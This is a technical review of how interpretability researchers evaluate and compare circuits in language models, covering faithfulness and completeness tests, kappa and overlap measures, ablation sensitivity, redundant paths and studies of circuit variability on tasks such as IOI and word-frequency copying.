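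A circuit can outperform the full model, and so score above 1 on faithfulness, if it omits heads that make the correct answer less likely. Such a score is not better than 1, because a faithfulness of 1.2 is as far from the full model's behaviour as 0.8.

The gap between b and b′ also affects how sensitive faithfulness is to a circuit's score. The gap is 1.27 for Greater-Than but only 0.28 for Hypernymy, in which the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". A 0.05 change in score therefore changes faithfulness by 0.04 on Greater-Than and by 0.18 on Hypernymy.

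Faithfulness shows only whether the circuit is sufficient. Researchers use other tests for what the circuit omits and what it could do without:

| Property | What the researcher does | What happens if the circuit has the property |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablates everything outside the circuit | Behaviour stays close to the full model's |
| Completeness | Removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model | The two still behave alike, whichever parts are missing |
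| Necessity | Ablates the circuit and keeps everything else | Performance drops sharply |
| Minimality | Removes each part of the circuit, if need be after removing others | The score changes noticeably for every part |

The completeness test in the table comes from Wang and colleagues. Nobody can run it in full on a large circuit, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls a circuit complete if removing it from the model ruins performance. This is the same as the necessity test, so two papers that both report completeness may have measured different things.

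A test of whether a circuit is necessary needs a control, since removing any large part of a network does some damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of components outside it that has the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

### Why equal averages are weak evidence

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to check that they are equally faithful, but this can miss differences on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts, while one circuit gives 4 and 4 and another gives 7 and 1. If the corrupted score is 0 and faithfulness is computed from the average logit difference, both circuits have a faithfulness of 1, though only the first matches the model on either prompt.

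Per-example agreement, the share of prompts on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, avoids this problem. If there are more than two possible answers, it is better to compare the answers themselves, because two circuits can be wrong in different ways. Like overlap, per-example agreement needs a chance baseline. If two circuits are each right on 80% of prompts and their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance.

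Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing two human raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For two circuits with 80% accuracy, the expected agreement is always 0.68, but the observed agreement can be anything from 60% to 100%:

| When the two circuits make errors | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
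|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same prompt | 60% | 0% | 60% | −0.25 |
| Independently | 64% | 4% | 68% | 0 |
| On the same prompt three-quarters of the time | 75% | 15% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Always on the same prompt | 80% | 20% | 100% | 1 |

Kappa becomes unstable when nearly every answer is right, because only the few errors can distinguish the circuits. Suppose each circuit makes one error on 100 prompts. The expected agreement is 0.9802, so kappa's denominator is only about 0.02. If both circuits miss the same prompt, kappa is 1. If they miss different prompts, they still agree on 98% of prompts, but kappa is −0.01. If neither makes an error, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. Researchers using kappa on an easy task need enough prompts, or hard enough ones, to collect a reasonable number of errors, and should report that number.

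A high kappa can also come from variation in prompt difficulty. Suppose every circuit gets all of the easy half of the prompts right and 60% of the hard half. Two circuits with independent errors on the hard prompts would each be 80% accurate overall and would agree on 76% of prompts, for a kappa of 0.25. Calculating kappa separately for the easy and hard prompts would remove this effect. Comparing the raw logit differences is also useful, since a circuit that narrowly prefers "Mary" and one that narrowly prefers "John" count as disagreeing even if their outputs are almost the same.

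Averages can hide large differences between prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit recovers on each prompt. The circuit came close to the full model on average, but scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

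When there are outliers, the score depends heavily on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the IOI circuit's score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues divided first. Neither order is wrong, but scores computed in different orders aren't comparable.

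### Correlating ablation scores

Researchers can also compare how much each edge matters in two analyses without choosing a circuit. They measure or estimate the effect of ablating each edge in both analyses, then correlate the two sets of effects. The result depends on the type of correlation.

Suppose the true effects of five edges are 10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a fast method estimates them as 9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pearson's correlation, which large values dominate, is above 0.99. Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of edges are in the same order in both lists, is −0.2 because the method reversed the order of the four small edges.

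Hanna and colleagues found that Pearson's and Kendall's correlations disagreed when they compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG had the higher Pearson correlation with the exact scores on every task, always above 0.8, but EAP had the higher Kendall correlation. They gave more weight to the Pearson result because unimportant edges dominate a rank correlation. The top-ranked edges only partly support this choice, since EAP-IG's matched those from exact patching better than EAP's for lists of up to about 50 edges, but not generally for longer ones.

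Two fast methods can also disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the slope in EAP's calculation with a different signal passed back through the network. Across five models and six tasks, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks on the same prompt had a mean rank correlation of 0.36. The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an IoU of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an IoU of 0.56.

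### Running one task's circuit on another task

Ablation can also show whether a circuit found for one task is able to perform a different one. Researchers call this cross-task faithfulness. To test a Hypernymy circuit on Capital–Country, in which the model completes "Tirana, the capital of", a researcher does the following:

1. Take the list of edges in the Hypernymy circuit.
2. Run the model on a clean Capital–Country prompt, and replace the activation of every edge not on the list with its value on a corrupted Capital–Country prompt.
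3. Calculate the faithfulness, and usually divide it by the faithfulness of Capital–Country's own circuit.

Only the list of edges carries over. All the activations come from Capital–Country prompts.

Hanna and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether overlap predicts faithfulness in 2024, using six tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, Hypernymy, Capital–Country, subject–verb agreement and Gender-Bias (choosing a pronoun after "The nurse said that"). They first checked overlap within a task. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manually found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For Greater-Than, the figure was 51%.

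A single missing edge can cause such a failure. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped with the exact-patching circuit more than EAP-IG's did but was far less faithful.

The comparison between tasks added two variants of Greater-Than and the reverse of Capital–Country, so that at least some pairs would be similar. For each of the nine tasks, the smallest circuit found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 was run on the other eight. Overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges.

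The correlation between overlap and cross-task faithfulness is weaker support for using overlap as a shortcut than it seems. Most pairs had little overlap and almost no cross-task faithfulness, while the deliberately similar pairs had a lot of both. A correlation across two such groups can be high even if overlap predicts little for the pairs in between, where a researcher would need the metric.

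Hypernymy and Capital–Country are one such pair, with a node IoU of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.20 on Hypernymy. No symmetric measure can predict both numbers. Two of the Greater-Than variants had a similar node IoU of 0.64, and each variant's circuit worked well on the other variant.

The Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, which probably explains most of the asymmetry. Hanna and colleagues therefore also tried containment. It captured the wide reach of the Hypernymy circuit but overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as Hypernymy and Greater-Than. They suggest weighting edges by importance instead, which would require researchers to publish their edge scores.

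Later studies confirmed that the two measures can support different conclusions. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with circuits for five tasks that need reasoning or knowledge of the world. In five language models, the circuits for form overlapped little with the other group or with one another. This low overlap suggests that there is no shared mechanism for linguistic form, but cross-task faithfulness suggests that there may be one, since the circuits for form performed each other's tasks better than they performed tasks from the other group.

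Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found a similar pattern in five newer models. Most pairs of tasks had a low IoU, with exceptions such as arithmetic written in digits and the same arithmetic written in words. Cross-task faithfulness separated arithmetic from language more clearly. They suggest that a few shared edges may account for much of a circuit's performance, so a low IoU doesn't show that two mechanisms are independent. They also warn that small gaps between clean and corrupted scores can inflate cross-task faithfulness. Their formula is especially sensitive to such gaps because it divides prompt by prompt before averaging.

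Their study also compares models without matching heads. Kisako and colleagues recorded each circuit's faithfulness on all ten tasks, then grouped circuits with similar scores across the tasks. They compared the groupings of different models with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.63 for two groups and 0.45 for four. With two groups, it ranged from 0.29 to 1 across pairs of models, so the comparison is fairly rough with only ten tasks.

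Tasks can look much more alike when similarity is measured by ablating another task's circuit rather than by keeping it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that, for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. But for EAP-IG circuits of single neurons, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's. The result for heads and MLP blocks is compatible with the near-zero cross-task faithfulness of most pairs in GPT-2 small, because removing a component that every task needs damages all of them, even if keeping it is not enough to perform any.

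### Sensitivity to the type of ablation

All these scores depend on the assumption that the ablation removes the information that matters for the task and leaves the rest of the model in a normal state. Miller and colleagues tested how much the choice of ablation affects a fixed circuit's score. Wang and colleagues had reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablated whole nodes, replaced activations with averages, and treated each token position separately.

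Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% with edge ablation at specific token positions, the method that best matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit. Replacing activations with values from another prompt, rather than averages, generally lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same method.

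The IOI circuit's score also depended on the test prompts, and was higher for sentences that name the two people in the order BABA than in the order ABBA. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extends cross-task faithfulness to such variants of one task. It takes an IOI circuit found on one sentence pattern and runs it on passive sentences, sentences with filler text and sentences about three people.

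Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because its weights come from a program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing that edge's activation with its value on another prompt changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero destroys the position information and breaks the calculation. Three discovery methods recovered the reference circuit perfectly when it matched the ablation, but had appeared to make mistakes when compared with the reference circuit for zero ablation.

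Researchers should test two circuits with the same ablation before comparing their faithfulness. If a paper describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, the ablation should be position-specific. When there is no obvious right choice, such as between replacing activations with averages or with values from another prompt, researchers should report results for both. If one circuit is more faithful under both, the difference is less likely to come from the ablation method.

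### Backup components and redundant paths

Even with a suitable ablation, faithfulness cannot distinguish between circuits that use different copies of the same function. In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván describe a small network in which node A does half of a task and node B₁ does the other half. A third node, B₂, can also do B₁'s half, but B₁ normally suppresses it. If a researcher ablates B₁, B₂ takes over, much as the backup name mover heads do in GPT-2 small. Researchers call this self-repair.

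The circuits {A, B₁} and {A, B₂} both perform the task perfectly. They have the same faithfulness and agree on every prompt, but their IoU is 1/3. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness when two different circuits are both faithful, and calls the non-uniqueness strong when the circuits overlap little.

The completeness test of Wang and colleagues shows that each two-node circuit is missing a node. Removing B₁ from the circuit {A, B₁} halves its score, while removing B₁ from the full model changes nothing. Only {A, B₁, B₂} passes. Scores from ablating one node at a time would be misleading here, because removing B₁ alone or B₂ alone has no effect on the full model.

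Whether a circuit should include its backup nodes depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know what the model normally does could reasonably leave out B₂, but one who wants to disable the behaviour needs all three nodes.

Two circuits can pass every test in the earlier table and still have an IoU of 1/3. Niels and Iván describe another network in which A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and so cancel out. The circuit {A} and the circuit containing all three nodes are both faithful, complete and minimal by the definitions of Wang and colleagues. The larger circuit counts as minimal because removing just one of the constant nodes ruins the output, so each seems necessary.

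Chen and colleagues attribute much of the incompleteness of circuits to OR gates, in which a component needs only one of several inputs. An AND gate needs all its inputs, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, and the faithfulness score does not determine which one.

The number of such circuits grows quickly with the number of OR gates. Ten OR gates of two edges each give 1,024 equally small and equally faithful circuits. These circuits can still overlap heavily. If they all share another 40 edges, two circuits chosen at random have about 45 of their 50 edges in common, for an IoU of 0.82.

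Most discovery methods copy corrupted values into a clean run, so they miss some or all OR edges, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example. Chen and colleagues therefore patched in both directions and tested this approach on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Their circuits were about as faithful as the usual ones, and removing them damaged the model more.

The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, the improvement was equivalent to about 11 more shared edges with ACDC and about 45 more with Edge Pruning, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. OR gates therefore cause some of the disagreement between runs, but these gains are small compared with the differences Méloux and colleagues found between circuits when they changed the data or the settings.

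The gate labels are less certain. Chen and colleagues label an edge OR if only the clean-into-corrupted search finds it, so noise could produce this label for an edge close to the cut-off. Reassuringly, the inputs to an OR gate in the IOI circuit almost always came from heads with the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions. If that holds generally, two circuits that differ only in their OR edges have different components but probably the same algorithm.

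### Circuit size and formal tests

A large circuit can pass a faithfulness test easily, and the full model always passes, which particularly affects comparisons between tasks. Kisako and colleagues first kept the top 2.5% of edges for every task. Spelling out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words needs fewer edges than that, so the spelling circuits probably contained unnecessary edges, and some could partly do the arithmetic as well. When they instead used the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85, cross-task scores in Qwen3-8B fell, most of all for the spelling circuits.

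Random circuits of various sizes provide a baseline for judging a circuit's faithfulness. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) used this baseline to test four circuits from earlier research and two that programmers had built into small transformers. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness is very unlikely to be due to chance.

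Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

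| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness, so neither circuit is minimal. If these circuits were the reference for an overlap score, a discovery method that correctly left out the unnecessary edges would lose recall.

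In the first two tests, passing is weaker evidence than failing. A circuit passes if its departure from the ideal is not statistically significant, which is more likely when the test uses few prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass. The equivalence test also doesn't account for the size of the differences between the circuit and the model. A circuit would pass if its logit difference were 3 higher than the model's on half of the prompts and 3 lower on the other half, so the test cannot replace a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

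When testing necessity on IOI and Greater-Than, they also found the strange result that ablating the whole model with values from corrupted prompts did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. The effect disappeared when they ablated with zeros instead, so they advise against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it.

Another safeguard is to test a circuit with a different kind of intervention. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade text, checks its circuits with DAS and with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations. Both methods have their own weaknesses, but a flaw in one ablation method is unlikely to produce the same false result in DAS and steering too.

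## Whether different circuits perform different computations

Researchers who find that two circuits share few edges often conclude that the model uses two different mechanisms. That follows only if three other things are true:

1. The circuits overlap less than two circuits for the same mechanism would.
2. Each mechanism has only one circuit that passes the tests, so a different circuit means a different mechanism.
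3. The edges that differ do work that one case needs and the other doesn't.

Méloux and colleagues found low overlap between circuits for the same task and model when they changed only the prompts or the settings. An IoU of 0.4 between the circuits for two kinds of input may therefore be no lower than those changes alone would produce.

### Several valid explanations of one network

The clearest evidence that a mechanism can have more than one valid circuit comes from networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small MLPs on Boolean functions and searched in the two directions that interpretability research usually takes. They started from the network and counted the circuits that reproduce its behaviour without error, and the ways to interpret each circuit as an algorithm.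 They also started from candidate algorithms and counted those that match the network under interchange interventions, and the subspaces in which a single algorithm fits. They found more than one valid answer at every step, and the number grew steeply with network size.

This is non-identifiability. Unlike the sampling noise discussed in earlier sections, it would remain even with more data. A Boolean function of two variables has only four possible inputs, and several explanations can match its output on all four.

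A network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, shows how this happens:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂,  h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),  output = h₁ − 2h₂.

On the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2, while h₂ is 0, 0, 0 and 1. One interpretation is that h₁ represents "at least one input is 1", h₂ represents "both inputs are 1", and the output combines them into "at least one but not both". Another is that h₁ counts the ones, and the network subtracts 2 if the count is 2. If any output above 0.5 counts as a 1, both interpretations predict every output correctly, even after a researcher swaps the values of h₁ or h₂ between inputs.

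Stricter tests can rule out some explanations. If a researcher sets h₁ to 2 and h₂ to 0, the output is exactly 2, as the counting interpretation predicts but the logical one does not. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers a looser standard, which accepts any explanation that helps people predict or control the network. That standard is reasonable for many purposes, but inferring different computations from low overlap still requires that there be only one valid circuit.

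### Circuits for rare and common words

Results from toy networks don't show whether this matters in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones.

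The rule doesn't depend on the words, so the researchers could change the words without changing the task. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition that mixes the bands. They generated three separate sets of prompts for each of the five conditions and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

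| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Accuracy of the full circuit | Accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 62% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 12% |

Almost all of the difference between the circuits that ACDC found for different word-frequency bands in the 1.4B model comes from drawing new prompts. Circuits for different bands had an IoU of about 0.37, and two circuits for the same band had an IoU of only 0.385. The bands have a statistically reliable effect in every model, but it lowers the IoU by only 0.01 to 0.03. If the researchers had run ACDC only once per band, they would have seen the low IoU and more edges for the rarest words (about 2,570) than for the most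 common (about 2,020), which could have looked like evidence of extra machinery for rare words.

The edges that appeared in only one condition were also unstable. About 90% of them turned up in just one of the three runs for that condition. Of the edges found in all five conditions, 57% to 82% turned up in all three runs.

### Testing circuits on each other's inputs

Even unstable edges might perform specialised computations. A transfer test checks this by running the circuit from one condition on prompts from another, as cross-task faithfulness does with tasks. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones.

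Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That is plausible, and in a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Still, circuits from the rarer bands averaged 83% on their own prompts, and replacing them with circuits from common words lowered that average by about 11 percentage points. In the other three models above 70M parameters, the drop was 4 to 9 points. The whole circuits are therefore similar in function but not fully interchangeable.

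The researchers isolated the edges that differ by starting with the edges common to all five conditions, adding the other edges from one band's circuit, and measuring how much accuracy rose on each band. Transfer efficiency is the average rise on the other bands divided by the rise on the band's own prompts. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band's own prompts and by an average of 73.3 points on the other bands, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency was 81%, in the 70M model. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

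These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because the added edges appear to include those that two, three or four conditions share. We would expect shared edges to help on other bands. Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as specific to one band, but the 75.6-point rise equals the whole gap between the common edges (12%) and the full circuit (88%), and the same is true in the other models.

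A different result is better evidence that the edges unique to one band contribute little. When the researchers kept only the edges that at least three of the five conditions shared, the reduced circuits closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap in every model above 70M parameters, so the edges found in only one or two conditions contributed almost nothing. The reduced circuits for different bands are still not identical, with an IoU of 0.66 in the 1.4B model.

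Some specialisation may remain. The added edges helped their own band slightly more than the others in every model, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues suspect that the ablation causes this, because the difference disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But zeros reduced accuracy in the three largest models to almost nothing, which left little room for a difference to appear. With averages instead of zeros, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in those three models it rose to 5 to 7 points.

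The results were similar with a different discovery method. EAP-IG selected quite different edges from ACDC, with an IoU of 0.28 to 0.60, and its circuits did at most 4.6 points better on their own band than on others. In the replication on subject–verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

A transfer test can make circuits look interchangeable if it keeps more edges than the circuits contain. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges in the circuit and ablates all others. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit contains at least one of them.

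Suppose head A sends its output to heads B and C. One circuit contains the edge A→B and another contains A→C. They share no edges, so their IoU is 0, but source-level evaluation keeps both edges when testing either circuit. The researcher would therefore run the same network twice and find perfect agreement.

Edge-level and source-level evaluation can give very different results. In the 1.4B model, the edges common to all five conditions were 12% accurate at the edge level and about 97% accurate at the source level. Across the five models, the accuracy of these edges was 22 to 85 percentage points higher at the source level. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level evaluation as the main measure.

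### Swapping activations, and a control with two mechanisms

Makou and colleagues also looked for differences without using the circuits. They took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into a run on another prompt. In the models with more than 70M parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts came from the same band.

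This shows that the model represents the answer in the same format for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence that the model finds the answer in the same way, because the swap worked best late in the network, and at the last layer in two of the models. By then, the model may already have chosen its answer.

The one clear difference in processing was that the 1.4B model, which has 24 layers, settled on its final answer about seven layers later for the rarest words than for the most common. The researchers measured this by converting the residual stream at each layer into a prediction. They could not explain the delay. It is compatible with a single copying mechanism that works more slowly on rare words, but it shows that a model can be similarly accurate on two sets of words without reaching its answers in the same way.

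Finding no difference is informative only if the method can detect one. As a control, the researchers trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Seven learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers disabled only the copying, while ablating the MLP blocks there disabled only the memorised answers.

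In all six, the same analysis showed little specialisation between word bands but a clear difference between the rules. The average IoU was 0.79 for circuits for the same rule and 0.21 for circuits for different rules, where 0.14 would be expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the edges for one rule did not help with the other.

The control shows that transfer tests do not always report high transfer. However, it compares two very different mechanisms, copying with attention and recalling with MLP blocks. A smaller difference, such as a few extra steps for rare words, would be much harder to detect. Makou and colleagues estimate that their test could reliably detect only advantages above 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Because ACDC does not treat token positions separately, the test would also miss two bands using the same edge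 at different positions. Makou and colleagues limit their conclusion to components and edges, and do not rule out specialised features inside a component.

### Changing the settings instead of the inputs

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, kept the task fixed, varied the analysis, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would give compatible explanations of the same system, as they might have to in the technical documentation required by the EU's AI Act. Using GPT-2 small on the IOI task, Mahale crossed seven choices: the discovery objective, the ablation, the corruption, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis.

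One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 of the 18,480 planned combinations. In 52% of those, no circuit met the threshold. The remaining 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits. The median intersection over union (IoU) between the circuits from two combinations was 0.04, and only 1% of pairs had an IoU above 0.8.

A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few components or many. Two combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers, and the next, at 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale proposes that a claim should be filed only if at least 80% of defensible analyses support it, and the most common statement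 is far below that threshold. Even if everyone used the same evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, 59% of pairs would still conflict.

### How circuit size distorts the pooled results

The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A third had 10 edges and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot have an IoU above 0.001. The study's counts of circuits by size imply that 47% of all pairs could not have had an IoU above 0.04, even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. The median IoU of 0.04 is therefore mostly a result of the mixture of sizes, and gives little evidence about whether the analyses selected conflicting edges.

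Size also affects the statements. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges and removed size from the statement, the share of conflicting pairs fell from 73% to 27%. The share is almost the same if the statement still mentions size. That figure is an average across circuit sizes, with 45% of pairs conflicting at 10 edges and none at 5,000 or 10,000.

The comparison with random circuits changes direction:

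| Pairs with conflicting statements | All sizes pooled | Same size only |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered circuits | 73% | 27% |
| Random circuits of matching sizes | 68% | 42% |

When circuits of the same size are compared, discovered circuits are more stable than random ones overall, although discovered circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges still conflict more often than random ones. In the pooled results, discovered circuits seem less stable because a random circuit of 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP block in the model, so all such circuits lead to the same statement.

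The third pooled result, which concerns function, did not hold consistently when circuit size was fixed. In the pooled data, two circuits had different statements for 73% of pairs but differed on whether a prompt was right or wrong for only 40% of prompts, which suggests that the explanations vary more than the behaviour they explain. With size held fixed, the gap between these rates was negative at five of the ten sizes. Mahale reports all three problems and warns that they could affect any study whose settings produce circuits of different sizes.

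Makou and colleagues found the same problem when they pooled models. Across all five models, the share of edges common to every condition had a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size, but the average correlation within a single model was 0.01.

### How far the two studies conflict

Mahale argues against treating the circuits as interchangeable, mainly because they make different errors. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is almost exactly the agreement expected by chance (kappa = 0.015). Makou and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that circuits with different edges perform the same computation.

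Both could be right, because one varied the words and the other varied the method. The circuits for rare and common words were all found for the same task, using one method with the same ablation and threshold in each model. The IOI circuits were found with different ablations, corruptions and metrics. Miller and colleagues showed that the ablation partly defines the task, so circuits found with different ablations may be for slightly different tasks.

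The circuits also differed in accuracy. In the models above 70M, every copying circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. The smallest IOI circuits were about 51% accurate, roughly chance for a choice between two names. A circuit at chance accuracy has a kappa near zero with every other circuit, even one that captures the mechanism perfectly, so a low kappa for these circuits shows only that they failed to capture the behaviour.

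Poor circuits are not the whole explanation, however. Mahale found a kappa below 0.05 at every size, even where average accuracy reached 95%.

The choice of measure explains more of the conflict. On kappa, the only measure both studies used, their results are much closer than their conclusions, because the copying circuits also had low kappas. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts in the models larger than 70M parameters. If the circuits' errors were independent, agreement would fall in almost the same range, from 79% for two circuits with 88% accuracy, the average in the 1.4B model, to 93% for two with 96.4% accuracy. The kappas were 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands and near zero for circuits from the same band.

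Circuits from the same band had a lower kappa than circuits from different bands, which is strange because they should agree at least as well if kappa reflects the computation. This may be because the two circuits were not tested on the same prompts. Circuits from the same band came from different draws, each with its own test prompts. If the researchers matched prompts by their position in each set, the errors would be unrelated and kappa would be about zero even for identical circuits.

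The same problem could affect the IOI results. Mahale took the agreement measures unchanged from Makou and colleagues, and the seed determines the prompts. With five seeds, only about a fifth of pairs share a seed. If pairs tested on the same prompts had an average kappa of 0.15 and all other pairs had zero, the overall average would be 0.03, which is within the range that Mahale found across circuit sizes. Neither paper states whether the circuits in each pair shared their test prompts, so the low kappas are weak evidence that the circuits behave differently.

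### Experiments that could decide the question

A fairer test would keep only accurate circuits, compare those of similar size, and run them on the same prompts with the same ablation. It would then calculate kappa between each circuit and the full model as well as between pairs of circuits. The two numbers together are more informative than either alone:

| Kappa with the full model | Kappa between circuits | Likely explanation |
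|---|---|---|
| High | High | The circuits use different edges but reproduce the same behaviour, including the model's errors |
| Low | High | The circuits share a distortion, perhaps from the ablation |
| Low | Low | Each circuit makes errors of its own that the model doesn't make, so their disagreement is poor evidence of two mechanisms in the model |

Two circuits that each closely match the model must also match each other fairly closely. If each gives the same answer as the model on 95% of prompts, they must agree with each other on at least 90%. GPT-2 small rarely makes errors on standard IOI prompts, so the test would need to use harder prompts or compare logit differences instead.

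The test also needs an upper limit for kappa. To estimate it, researchers could run one circuit twice on the same clean prompts, inserting activations from different corrupted prompts each time. If the two sets of errors had a kappa of 0.3, a kappa of 0.25 between two different circuits would be close to the limit.

Removing a circuit can test whether the model contains separate routes to the same answer. Makou and colleagues removed each of 75 copying circuits in turn, keeping every other edge. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 circuits and to at most 0.4% for the other six, which suggests that no complete second route lay outside the removed circuit. The circuits may instead share some essential edges and differ in optional ones. Testing whether parts of the route have independent substitutes would require removing several circuits in combination.

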